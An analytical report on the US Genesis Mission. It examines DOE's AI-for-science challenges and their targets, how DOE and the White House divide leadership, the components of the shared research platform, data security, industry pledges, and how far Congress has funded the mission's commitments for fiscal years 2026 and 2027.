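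The expansion also reflects the number of agencies involved. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told reporters at the summit that agencies with biotechnology and health missions had "a tremendous amount of overlap", according to FedScoop. Those agencies would have had little reason to join if the list had been limited to DOE's problems.

These are good reasons for variety, but not necessarily for 33 challenges. The power grid, nuclear cleanup, particle physics and childhood cancer alone would test the platform in very different ways. But DOE could meet IFP's demand for measurable goals without shortening the list, by publishing a starting figure, a target and a date for each challenge.

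#### How DOE chose them

Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Under Secretary Darío Gil spoke of "lighthouse challenges" for the national laboratories just before the first list appeared. In an announcement republished by Brookhaven National Laboratory, DOE said it chose each challenge for its potential to bring "measurable benefits" to Americans and to use the mission's platforms and partnerships. DOE does not appear to have published the proposals it rejected or any scores.

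IFP found that the 26 challenges came largely from existing projects at the laboratories. The Department of Energy's current challenges page supports this. One of its examples is MALA, software developed by Sandia National Laboratories and a partner to predict how electrons behave in materials. For a system of 2,000 atoms, MALA is more than 5,000 times faster than the standard method. It won an award in 2023, two years before the mission began. Starting with proven work is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell how much of any later success is due to the mission.

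### Which challenges have targets

Only three of the 33 challenges on the Department of Energy's list set a clear numerical target: those on nuclear energy, the power grid and drug discovery. The February list also had three. The department has since added drug discovery and, when it merged the NNSA challenges, dropped a promise to cut planning and paperwork at nuclear weapons sites by more than half.

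Several others have a date, a rough ambition or a description of the speed they hope to reach. The table gives the clearest examples.

| Challenge | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Deployment at least twice as fast, operating costs more than 50% lower | None |
| Power grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster, cost and reliability at least 10% better | None |
| Drug discovery | Half the time to reach patients, twice as many drug treatments | Ten years |
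| Quantum systems | A scientifically useful quantum computer | 2028 |
| Nuclear cleanup | "Significant" reduction in an estimated $540 billion liability | 2040 |
| Nuclear emergencies | Response in hours instead of days | None |
| Weapon components | Development in months instead of years | None |

The quantum deadline comes from a separate $215 million effort that the Department of Energy began in September 2026, not from the challenge's description. Drug discovery is therefore the only challenge whose description includes both a numerical target and a deadline.

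That target is flawed because halving development time would not by itself double the number of treatments. Suppose 50 drugs that will eventually succeed enter development each year. After a transition period, 50 will finish each year whether development takes ten years or five. Patients would benefit from getting each drug sooner, but doubling the number of drugs would also require more candidates or fewer failures. Faster development might save enough money to pay for more candidates.

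The grid target is also ambiguous. If AI cut a $150 monthly electricity bill by 10 percent, the household would pay $135. But if demand from data centres would otherwise have raised the bill to $180, a 10 percent saving would leave the household paying $162, more than it pays now, and DOE could still say it had met the target. DOE needs to state which comparison it means and define reliability, which could refer to how often the power fails or how long it stays off.

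Nuclear energy has the most developed targets. The Department of Energy now says that Prometheus, its $60 million nuclear project, aims to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster. If a reactor took four years to design and license, two to manufacture and four to build, those improvements would cut the total from ten years to about five, even with no change in construction time. The savings would be much smaller for a reactor that spent most of its ten years under construction.

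Some projects have more precise goals than the challenges they serve. Brookhaven and the quantum technology company Infleqtion want to cut the time needed to calibrate a quantum sensor from hours to minutes and at least double its signal-to-noise ratio. They could check both goals within a nine-month project.

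## How DOE and the White House run the mission

Official descriptions of the Genesis Mission differ on who leads it. In July the White House described the mission as "led by the White House", and NASA named the White House science office, OSTP, as the leader. Dahlkamp called it an "Energy Department-led effort", and Zhang described it similarly in November. On the mission's website, the Department of Energy lists itself first, "in collaboration with" OSTP.

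The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) largely settles who runs the mission. It gives "general leadership" to the president's science adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Michael Kratsios holds that post and also directs OSTP. The Energy Secretary is responsible for carrying out the mission "within DOE" and for building the platform that the other agencies will share.

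The White House is therefore right about the mission as a whole. But reporters understandably call the mission DOE's, because DOE runs the platform, the competition and the Consortium, which are the parts most researchers and companies deal with.

| Who | Main duties under the order |
|---|---|
| Energy Secretary (Chris Wright) | Set the mission's priorities inside DOE; build and operate the platform; propose the first challenges and update the list every year; set rules for outside partners; report to the president every year |
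| Science adviser (Michael Kratsios) | Lead the mission and issue guidance; expand the list of challenges; bring agencies together; coordinate fellowships; look for international partners |
| National Science and Technology Council | Serve as the forum where the science adviser coordinates the agencies and where they propose challenges |
| Participating agencies | Use the platform for research that fits the challenges, as far as their laws, missions and budgets allow |

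The National Science and Technology Council is a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across departments. The order gives the council no money for the mission and no power over agencies' budgets. It is useful to Kratsios mainly because it already brings the right officials together.

This division of work dates from the start of the mission. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) assigned the science adviser to coordinate with NSF, NIST and NIH, eight months before most of the other agencies announced their contributions.

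### Darío Gil's job

The order allows the Energy Secretary to put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations. Wright chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, according to a DOE announcement republished by NETL, one of the department's laboratories. The department calls Gil "DOE's director for the Genesis Mission", which is more exact than the common title "mission director" because he has no formal authority over NASA or NIH.

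Inside DOE his position is much stronger. When he told the House science committee about the mission in December 2025, all 17 national laboratory directors sat behind him, FedScoop reported. DOE has organised the laboratories' experts into three teams that work on data, infrastructure and AI models. Brian Spears is the mission's technical director.

Gil also recruits partners and makes the case for the mission in Congress. He told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that for the mission to last, it needs more money for research and a bipartisan law that establishes it. A later president could revoke the executive order alone but would need Congress to repeal a law. A law could also give the mission's director powers that the order does not.

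### What DOE can ask of other agencies

Neither Wright nor Gil can tell another agency how to spend its money. The order creates no common fund, and it does not change any agency's legal authority or the White House budget office's role in preparing budgets. The contributions announced in July are consistent with this. The Department of the Interior wrote that it would itself "direct" its $110 million, and NIH described the Bio Genesis Mission as an "NIH-led contribution". An agency could still choose to pay DOE for computing or joint research.

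The order's strongest instruction to other agencies is that those taking part "shall use the Platform" for research that matches the challenges, but only as far as their own missions, existing law and funding from Congress allow. An agency with no interest can apparently stay out, because the order tells the science adviser to convene "relevant and interested agencies".

Suppose Gil's staff want records from NIH's studies of childhood cancer to train a model. Gil could ask for them and offer use of DOE's supercomputers in return, but could not demand them. Kratsios could raise the request in the council or issue guidance that favours sharing. NIH would still have to check what the families had consented to and what privacy law permits. If NIH refused, DOE would have to take the matter to the health secretary or the president. Agencies may be reluctant to refuse, though, because Kratsios works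 directly for the president.

He also has some influence over future budgets. UIDP reports that OSTP released its annual memo on research priorities, covering fiscal year 2028, on 21 July, the day before the summit. Agencies use these memos to prepare their budget requests, so an agency that wants more money has a good reason to show that its plans match the priorities. UIDP considers the Genesis Mission the most visible example of the White House applying its new approach to science across agencies.

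The other tools depend mainly on cooperation:

| Tool | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared challenges | Agencies connect their own research to the official list | The order has no penalty for an agency that does little |
| Platform access | DOE offers computers, models and data that many agencies lack | DOE's machines have limited capacity |
| Data agreements | Agencies agree on what to share and how to protect it | Each agency remains bound by its own privacy and security rules |
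| Joint funding calls | Agencies coordinate grants or prizes, as DOE and NSF are doing for autonomous laboratories | Each needs money of its own |
| Guidance to applicants | NSF's letter encourages researchers to align proposals with the mission | Researchers can ignore it |

Platform access is probably the most persuasive of these. The Department of Veterans Affairs has a million veterans' DNA samples but no supercomputer as powerful as DOE's, so it gains by taking part. An agency with enough computing of its own has less reason to change how it works.

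### Whether DOE and the White House met the deadlines

The order set deadlines counted in days from 24 November 2025. For several, it is unclear whether the officials responsible finished on time.

| Deadline | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | DOE sends Kratsios at least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February; it is unclear when Kratsios received them |
| 22 February 2026 | DOE identifies available computing resources | Unclear |
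| 22 February 2026, if DOE sent its list on the last permitted day | Kratsios reviews the list and coordinates a longer one with other agencies | The longer list appeared on 22 July |
| 24 March 2026 | DOE identifies the first datasets and models, and plans how to add other organisations' data securely | Unclear |
| 22 July 2026 | DOE reviews its robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear |
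| 21 August 2026 | DOE seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | DOE and the NNSA presented demonstrations in June and July |
| 24 November 2026 | DOE sends the president its first annual report | Unclear; the order does not require DOE to publish it |

The longer list of challenges looks like the clearest delay. Zhang reported the publication of DOE's own list on 12 February. Even if Kratsios received it only that day, his 30 days ended in mid-March, four months before other agencies' challenges appeared. But the order required him to "coordinate the development" of the longer list within that time, which may not mean finishing it.

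DOE can make a better case for the August deadline. On 24 June the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle for flight tests. Its engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight much faster and more cheaply than usual. The NNSA called this "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". A month later, DOE showed a video of the platform at the summit.

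The order asks for an "initial operating capability", a term that normally means people can use a basic version of a system. Aires Tide suggests that NNSA staff could use some of the tools for real work, but the NNSA led that project, so the project is weak evidence that a university or another agency could have done the same. The video showed what outside users would be able to do, but did not show them doing it. However, the order only requires DOE to "seek" to demonstrate the platform, and only if it has the money, so DOE could reasonably say that it complied.

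Missing a deadline would have had few legal consequences, since the order gives nobody the right to enforce it in court. The annual report could be more useful than the earlier deadlines because it must cover the platform's status, who uses it, what companies contribute and what measurable scientific advances the work has produced. If DOE published it, outsiders could answer many of the questions that the July announcements left open.

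### The American Science and Security Platform

The platform is a way to connect equipment that DOE mostly already owns. A scientist who wants to combine an X-ray experiment at one laboratory with a simulation at another may need two accounts, two applications for time and a way to move data between the laboratories. The platform should let her, or an AI agent working for her, do all of this through one system. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* lists the platform's main components as supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and production equipment.

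The first large payment towards it was the package of more than $320 million that DOE announced in December 2025. Gil told Congress that the money was for the American Science Cloud and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, known as ModCon. But most of it went elsewhere. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, lists the largest items:

| Item | Sum |
|---|---|
| "AI investments", not described further | $87 million |
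| Institutes that help scientists use supercomputers (SciDAC) | $78.8 million |
| Supercomputing research in basic energy sciences | $47.6 million |
| American Science Cloud | $40 million |
| ModCon | $30 million |
| Research to speed up work at DOE's large shared instruments | $30 million |
| **Total of these items** | **$313.4 million** |

The cloud and ModCon together received $70 million, about 22 percent of the package. The rest may well help the mission, but much of it supports broader scientific computing, which DOE had funded for years.

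The Department of Energy divided the same package differently, into the cloud, ModCon, 14 robotics projects and 37 awards for preparing data and developing models. The two lists do not match closely enough to show how much the robotics projects received.

#### The American Science Cloud

The American Science Cloud, the part of the platform that researchers log in to, is a layer of software connecting computers, data and instruments that stay at the laboratories. The Department of Energy (2026) describes it as "not centralized servers", unlike commercial clouds, which run on a company's own data centres.

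In a presentation in the spring, DOE told applicants that the software should keep catalogues of data and AI models, move data between sites, and help users train models or run simulations. It should also check who each user is and how much computing time they may use. An "agentic framework" should let AI agents carry out work across several machines.

The Department of Energy named 17 initial infrastructure partners for the cloud, including three supercomputing centres, the network that carries data between laboratories, and a digital twin of a fusion experiment at General Atomics. The $40 million went to four laboratories, according to AIP.

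Keeping the data and computers where they are saves DOE from copying enormous datasets into one place and lets each laboratory keep running its own machines. But the cloud then depends on many organisations agreeing on formats, security rules and software. If one laboratory changes how its computer accepts jobs, somebody has to update the connection, or users lose access to the computer. DOE will need to pay for this kind of maintenance long after it builds the first version.

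#### ModCon

ModCon develops the AI models and the tools around them. AIP reports that ModCon's $30 million went to Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The aim is to build "self-improving" models, roughly meaning models whose own work helps produce better versions of them.

Much of ModCon's work is more ordinary but may be just as useful. One group, which DOE calls "data detectives", finds out what data the laboratories have and where it is. Others prepare the data for training, test models, work on safety and security, or draft simple agreements that companies and laboratories can sign. The software is meant to be reusable. If a fusion team and a chemistry team both need a program that checks an AI model's predictions against a simulation, ModCon can write most of it once.

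In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) also began planning a set of open-weight models for science and asked companies, universities and others how they might contribute. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Researchers could adapt these models without an account on DOE's platform, so the models could reach more scientists than the platform.

#### Robotics and automated laboratories

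The 14 robotics projects cover robots, automated laboratories and the automatic control of large experiments. DOE plans to connect such equipment to the platform so that an AI model can request an experiment and receive the measurements directly.

The DOE presentation listed two related projects as already under way. OPAL works on automated biology laboratories, and MOAT uses AI to run particle accelerators. Operators must keep an accelerator's many magnets and other parts in tune. Software that learns how these parts affect one another could correct a drifting beam faster, leaving more hours for experiments. In October, DOE chose a successor to MOAT, called MOAT-Core, for one of its large Phase II awards. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads MOAT-Core, whose shared software should work at several laboratories.

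#### The supercomputers

DOE already runs three very large computers for open science: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley. It is adding several more:

| Machine | Laboratory | Partners or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Built with the chipmaker AMD |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Successor to Frontier |
| Equinox | Argonne | Built with Oracle and NVIDIA |
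| Solstice | Argonne | Built with Oracle and NVIDIA; much larger than Equinox |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Successor to Perlmutter |

These machines do not appear to be part of the $320 million. When DOE and AMD announced Lux and Discovery in October 2025, they put the cost at about $1 billion in public and private money. At the time, DOE expected Lux and Equinox to be ready in the first half of 2026 and Discovery to arrive in 2028.

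It is less clear which of the new machines outside teams can use now. Before the platform's first demonstration, a DOE official told FedScoop that the department would show its progress in "building AI supercomputers", so at least some of them were presumably unfinished. This matters for the projects chosen in July, because a nine-month project can't benefit from a computer that arrives in 2028.

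#### The platform in July

The summit audience saw the platform only in a pre-recorded video, which started after several delays. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that some people were slightly disappointed, while others were glad to see anything of a system still in development. Jens Dilling, director of the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, was impressed. Some of his staff had built parts of the platform, but he had never seen it working as a whole.

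The most concrete progress was single sign-on, which lets people from any partner institution enter the system with one login. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that this had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one. That seems plausible, because each laboratory has its own rules about who may use its machines, and the laboratories must trust one another's checks on users.

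The IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* advises DOE to be selective about which parts of the platform it develops. This is sensible because technology companies already sell AI models and software for running agents, and improve them quickly, but cannot easily supply decades of laboratory data or access to a particle accelerator. DOE is partly following the advice by offering commercial models through the platform, though it is also developing its own models and agent framework.

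### From an award to computing time

All the teams selected in July are supposed to get access to the platform. Stanford's project on bands of moist air that bring heavy rain is a good example, because training a weather model can take a lot of computing. DOE and FedScoop have described parts of the process, and together they suggest something like this:

1. **Agreement and checks.** Stanford signs its award agreement, and DOE vets the team members who will use the platform.
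2. **Login.** A researcher signs in with her Stanford account. Stanford confirms who she is, and the platform decides what she may open.
3. **AI models.** Through a service called the Model Access Gateway, she chooses a commercial or DOE model and generates a key, a code that lets her own software use it. The model might help her write programs or check old weather records for errors.
4. **Data.** She searches the catalogue for rainfall and satellite records and has them moved to the computer where she will train her forecasting model.
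5. **Computing time.** The team receives an allocation, a fixed number of hours on one of DOE's supercomputers.
6. **The run.** Her job waits in a queue, trains the model and returns the results.

The third step should be quick. According to the video, users would have "no waiting on procurement", meaning that Stanford would not have to buy access to each model separately. The fifth step will probably be harder, because DOE did not guarantee the winners computing time and expected requests to exceed supply.

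Suppose training her model takes 20,000 processor-hours. With 250 processors, the run would take 80 hours, a little over three days. If her team received only 5,000 processor-hours, she would have to train a smaller model or pay for computing time elsewhere. If the job spent three weeks in the queue, a faster computer would make little difference to her schedule. DOE could show how well the platform serves outside teams by publishing how long they wait and how much computing time they receive.

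The National Laboratory of the Rockies confirms that Phase I teams can use the American Science Cloud to develop and test their methods. It is unclear how many had started using it by the autumn.

#### Researchers without an award

Spears told the summit that the platform "levels the playing field" for participating institutions. That would especially help small universities, which often cannot afford large computers or many commercial AI subscriptions. But it is unclear which institutions will get access, because DOE promises on its website to open "parts" of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies" without defining "qualified".

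The executive order calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships that include access to the platform, and DOE has to report each year on how many student researchers take part. DOE began opening the Consortium to universities in July, after a separate summit with them. Its online resource library also has free teaching materials on AI and data management. Students can learn the methods from these materials, but they still need computing power to apply them to large projects.

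### Health records and security

As part of the mission, the White House plans to use DOE's supercomputers to analyze veterans' health records and genomes, and to give researchers "secure access" to long-term health studies. It did not explain how DOE and the other agencies would protect this private information.

Removing names would not be enough. A child with an extremely rare tumour might be the only such patient of that age in a state, so a record of age, diagnosis and state could identify them. A genome is even harder to anonymize, because it is unique to a person (apart from identical twins) and reveals something about relatives.

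One common safeguard is a secure enclave, a closed section of a computer where approved researchers can analyse data but cannot copy it out. DOE's plans for the American Science Cloud include enclaves. Researchers could study heart disease among veterans inside one, and staff could check that only overall results left it, such as how much a genetic variant raises the risk.

AI makes this harder because a model sometimes memorises parts of its training data. If researchers released a model trained on veterans' records, someone might be able to extract details about an individual. DOE and the Department of Veterans Affairs will have to decide whether the model itself can leave the enclave, and how to test it first. Keeping it inside would be safest, but then fewer doctors and scientists could use it.

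The order requires the platform to respect privacy, classification and intellectual property protections, and it does not weaken existing privacy law. It also requires DOE to set strict rules for outside users. It leaves the details to the department. In the spring, a group of experts from across DOE was still working out a plan for cybersecurity and vetting users.

Single sign-on makes the platform much easier to use, but a stolen account could give an intruder access to systems at several laboratories. DOE can reduce this risk by limiting what each account can open and by asking for more proof of identity before anyone reaches sensitive data. However, every extra check slows down legitimate users, which is the problem single sign-on was supposed to solve.

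The same problem is more serious in weapons research. The NNSA funds its own teams to work on the platform, and they collaborate closely with teams funded by the Office of Science. The teams can share software and methods without sharing classified information. It is unclear how far the open and classified parts of the platform will connect, and DOE may have good reasons not to disclose this.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

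DOE began by signing agreements with individual companies and other organisations. It announced the first group in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Two months later, it created the Genesis Mission Consortium to give such partners a single point of contact.

The Consortium helps members find partners, tells them about funding opportunities and handles agreements. This could save a good deal of time, because a company offering the same software to ten laboratories might otherwise have to negotiate ten contracts. The Consortium's working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics.

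By the July summit the Consortium had 63 members: all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. It did not yet include universities, although they lead most of the projects DOE selected the same day.

#### How much of the $800 million is cash

The Department of Energy (DOE) counted different kinds of support towards its $800 million. Only the direct funding is clearly cash, and DOE did not say how much of the total was direct funding.

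The value of the in-kind support is hard to measure. Suppose a cloud company pledges $10 million in credits at its normal prices. If some of its machines would otherwise stand idle, the credits cost the company much less than that. If scientists use only 40 percent of the credits before they expire, they get $4 million worth of computing. The company may also gain future customers, because researchers who build their software around its cloud may find it expensive to leave. The credits can still be a good deal for a team that needs them, but the amount used would be a better measure of their value than the amount pledged.

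In October 11 industry partners pledged a much larger sum, $2.4 billion. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), a report from an Indian news agency, gives these amounts:

| Partner | Pledge in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| Six others, including Amazon Web Services and Micron | About $400 million in total |
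| **Total** | **$2.4 billion** |

Wilkinson reports that these pledges are for the Consortium, but neither article says whether they include the $800 million from July. If they do, the companies added about $1.6 billion in October. If they don't, the Consortium has pledges of about $3.2 billion, more than ten times what DOE had available for its own competition.

Neither figure is shown to be part of the $5 billion. The White House described that sum as federal commitments from agencies, while the companies' pledges are private support that DOE announced separately. Adding the two July figures would give $5.8 billion, but that total would combine agencies' budgets with the list price of cloud computing.

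### The partnership with Japan

The order also tells the science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries. The first large agreement came in June 2026, when DOE began a $1 billion research partnership with Japan's education and science ministry and its industry ministry.

Scientists from DOE's laboratories and Japanese research institutions will form joint teams. Their first project is to develop laboratory systems that use AI and robots. Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government contractors, says the collaboration covers automated laboratories, quantum technology, materials, fusion, biotechnology and particle physics.

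That is a practical place to start, since both countries are building such laboratories anyway. If an American and a Japanese laboratory can run the same instructions, a team in one country could check the other's results or use its equipment. The two sides would first have to agree on how to describe experiments, how to record measurements, and which data they may share.

It is unclear how DOE and Japan will divide the $1 billion, what period it covers, or how much of it is in-kind. Japan's share cannot be part of the $5 billion in federal commitments. DOE's share could be, but there is no public evidence that the White House counted it, and GovConWire describes the partnership as an earlier step that the July announcement built on.

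## Where the money comes from and how much is secured

Agencies are paying for most of their Genesis Mission commitments out of general research budgets. Congress has not passed a law that provides the $5 billion, and a large part of that total depends on a fiscal year 2027 budget that Congress had not finished as of early December 2026.

Congress usually funds research through large accounts and lets agencies choose the projects, so an agency can have the money for a Genesis commitment that Congress never voted on. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NSF about $8.1 billion for its eight research directorates, and NSF can build automated laboratories with that money without any law that mentions the mission. Two days after the July announcement, UIDP wrote that it was unclear where the money would come from, and that Congress had appropriated nothing for the mission beyond an original $300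 million. That is a fair description of money meant specifically for Genesis, but it leaves out the larger accounts.

### What paid for the first awards

Congress set aside money for this kind of work in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law passed in July 2025, more than four months before the mission existed. The law provided $150 million for DOE to clean and organise scientific data for AI and $115 million for the NNSA to speed up national security work with AI, according to the charter for the Kratsios hearing, a background paper from the House science committee.

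Those sums were too small to cover the more than $320 million in awards DOE announced that December. DOE credited both the reconciliation law and "other DOE appropriations" in its announcement (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). Even if DOE used all $265 million from the law, at least $55 million came from its ordinary budget. If the NNSA kept its $115 million for its own work, the ordinary budget supplied at least $170 million.

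The 278 projects draw on DOE money from fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Congress finished the 2026 science budgets almost four months late, and Trump signed DOE's on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. NSF and NASA made their 2026 commitments from reduced budgets. APS News (2026) reports that NSF's budget fell by 3.4 percent and NASA's by 1.1 percent, while those of other science agencies stayed flat or rose.

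Researchers may not get money soon even after Congress appropriates it. APS News reports that the White House budget office has been unusually slow to release 2026 funds to NSF and NIH. It also mentions fears that the administration would ask Congress to take some money back, as it did in 2025.

### The request for 2027

For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for DOE's Office of AI and Quantum, which the department created in late 2025. UIDP puts the request for the mission at $1 billion. The office also handles quantum technology, which may explain the difference.

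Very little of this would have been extra money for science at the Department of Energy. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, its main funder of basic research, which is $1.10 billion less than in 2026. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows the combined budget of all the offices under Darío Gil rising by only $116 million, or 1.4 percent, to $8.38 billion. In effect, the cut to the Office of Science would have paid for most of the new office.

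AIP reports that the request would reduce computing research by 1 percent and fusion by 6 percent, so other fields would lose much more than the average cut of 13 percent. DOE would also end most of its data management for earth and environmental sciences. That is an odd cut, because the Genesis Mission needs well-organised data and 26 of its July projects are about water.

When DOE reorganised its physics programmes, ScienceInsider, the news service of the journal Science, interviewed several physicists, who all expected their own programmes to lose money to Genesis. Their prediction fits the budget request, but it is not evidence that DOE moved the money.

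Other science agencies would have lost a larger share of their budgets. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) lists proposed cuts of 47 percent to NASA's science programmes and 10 percent to NIH. NSF's budget would have fallen by about 55 percent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. According to the hearing charter, NSF expected to fund 7 percent of the proposals it received, down from 18 percent. Its spending on AI research would also have been lower than in 2025.

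The administration's request for NIST would increase funding for AI work by $17 million but cut quantum work by $28 million and biotechnology work by $19 million. Quantum and biotechnology are both on the mission's list of challenges.

### How Congress responded

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that neither chamber of Congress agreed to the $1.2 billion. But both were willing to fund the mission in other ways.

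The House energy and water bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, according to the Appropriations Committee's summary. That is $125 million more than in 2026 and nearly $1.4 billion more than the administration requested. The committee mentions Genesis among the computing and AI work it wants to expand. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that the committee supports the mission but wants more detail about its costs and the infrastructure it needs.

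The Senate committee's draft, released in November, is more specific. Wilkinson reports that it caps funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, or 39 percent of the $1.2 billion request. If DOE pays for its three-year projects in equal annual instalments, Prometheus and the 12 larger awards from October will need about $73 million in their second year. That would still leave almost $395 million for the shared platform, new awards and everything else.

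Congress also favored much more funding for the other science agencies than the administration had proposed. The House figures for NSF and NASA science below come from *Appropriations Update*, a newsletter on federal spending.

| Budget | Administration's request for FY2027 | Drafts in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| DOE Office of Science | $7.14 billion, down 13% | House: $8.525 billion, up $125 million |
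| DOE Office of AI and Quantum | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers; Senate allows up to $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices |
| NSF | $3.96 billion, down 55% | House: $7 billion, down 20% |
| NASA science | Down 47% | House: $6 billion, down 17% |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, while the administration had wanted a 23 percent cut.

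If Congress passes budgets close to these drafts, agencies will find it easier to keep their July promises without cutting other research. Under the House figure, NSF would still have $1.75 billion less than in 2026.

### Where the 2027 bills stand

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October with no finished spending bills. A month earlier, Congress had passed a stopgap law that keeps agencies running until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

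The Senate was late even in producing drafts. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on 12 November, and it had released all 12 by 23 November, according to Brumidi Group's *Appropriations Update* (2026). The defence bill, which funds the Department of War, and the health bill, which funds NIH, matter most for the larger commitments. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's own use in mid-November.

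At the end of November, another stopgap seemed likely. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, as expecting one to last "until sometime in February or March". The administration reportedly preferred 31 March, while some Democrats wanted February. Either date would leave the final decision to the Congress elected in November, which takes office in January. If lawmakers reach no agreement by 11 December, agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year.

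A stopgap is a particular problem for programmes that are supposed to grow quickly. The Department of War planned to increase spending on DB-FORGE, its computing system for biology, from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027. If DB-FORGE had its own budget line, 72 days at the 2026 rate would give it about $6 million by 11 December, instead of the planned $30 million. By 31 March it would have $15 million instead of $75 million. In practice stopgaps fund broader accounts, so the department may be able to move some money within them, but it can't easily do that for the whole $1.3 billion it planned for 2027.

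The department could also get money through a reconciliation bill. Daniels (2026) notes in *FY 2027 Defense Funding* that Congress had such a bill to consider after the November elections, in addition to the ordinary defence budget. It is unclear whether any of the department's Genesis money depends on one.

### How much Congress has provided

The commitments that agencies have put figures on, about $3.6 billion without the Department of the Interior, divide roughly like this:

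| Commitment | Sum | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Congress has provided money** | **About $0.9 billion** | |
| Department of War, FY2026 | More than $200 million | Year over; amount obligated not published |
| NSF, cloud laboratories | $380 million | Awards announced; later years may need new money |
| NSF, data systems | $83 million | Awards announced |
| DOE, the 278 projects | More than $250 million | From FY2025 and FY2026; later years of Prometheus may need new money |
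| **Part provided, part dependent on Congress** | **About $1.2 billion** | |
| NIH | More than $1.2 billion | Part obligated in FY2026, part planned for FY2027; no split published |
| **Mostly or wholly dependent on Congress** | **About $1.5 billion** | |
| Department of War, FY2027 | More than $1.3 billion | No full-year budget |
| NSF, datasets | Up to $100 million | Proposals were due on 4 November |
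| NASA | More than $100 million | Spread over "the next few years" |

Congress has provided money for commitments worth about 18 percent of the $5 billion, plus an unknown part of NIH's share. At least 30 percent depends mostly on budgets Congress has not passed. No agency has claimed the remaining $1.4 billion or so, which makes it impossible to classify.

The $0.9 billion may be too high. NSF will spread its $380 million over four years. If it pays the teams a year at a time, only $95 million would come from the 2026 budget and the other $285 million would depend on later ones. Similarly, $40 million of the Prometheus money could depend on Congress. With both adjustments, the amount already provided would fall to about $0.6 billion.

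It is even harder to tell how much agencies have spent. NIH did not say how much of its money it had obligated by July. Interior's $110 million is the most likely to be largely spent, because both years it covers are over, but it may not be part of the $5 billion.

### Whether the money is new

The $5 billion could include new money, money redirected from other research, and existing spending. For example, suppose an agency with $100 million for chemistry announces a $10 million commitment to Genesis. Congress might have given it an extra $10 million. The agency might instead have cancelled a planned round of ordinary chemistry grants and used the money for AI, or counted $10 million in AI grants that it was already paying. The announcement would look the same in each case, but only the extra money would increase the total amount of research, and counting existing grants would not change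 the research being done.

There is little sign of extra money. Kratsios said in July that the $5 billion would come from the agencies, even though total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Dahlkamp describes the announcement as part of an effort to steer existing research dollars towards AI. The clearest case of Congress adding money for AI in science is the $265 million in the reconciliation law, but much of that probably went to DOE's December awards, which the July total seems to exclude.

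Redirected money is easier to find than new money. NSF's cloud laboratories are new, for example, but NSF set them up while its overall budget was falling. DOE's competition created projects that would probably not exist otherwise, but it used money the department could have spent on other research.

How much of the $5 billion is relabelled existing funding depends mainly on NIH's $1.2 billion, which the agency described as "aligned" with the mission. If most of that money is for grants NIH would have made anyway, about a quarter of the total does little to change what gets funded.

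Critics worry most about what the redirected money would otherwise have paid for. UIDP reports that congressional staff feared agencies would take the money from programmes Congress had already approved. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under President Biden, who called the DOE competition "a good thing to do" but was concerned about the proposed cut to NSF. He pointed out that NSF funded much of the early research behind today's AI and that DOE does a different job.

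#### The administration's reply

The administration has responded to parts of this criticism. Zhang wrote in November that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. NSF told Liu that its work complements DOE's and that the two agencies' leaders coordinate their plans.

The White House also makes a broader argument about who should pay for research. OSTP wrote in the report it released the day before the summit that American companies now spend roughly $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times what government and universities spend together. It wants federal money to support shared facilities and joint centres that make the whole research system more productive, according to UIDP. If AI makes research much more productive per dollar, a smaller budget could still produce more science.

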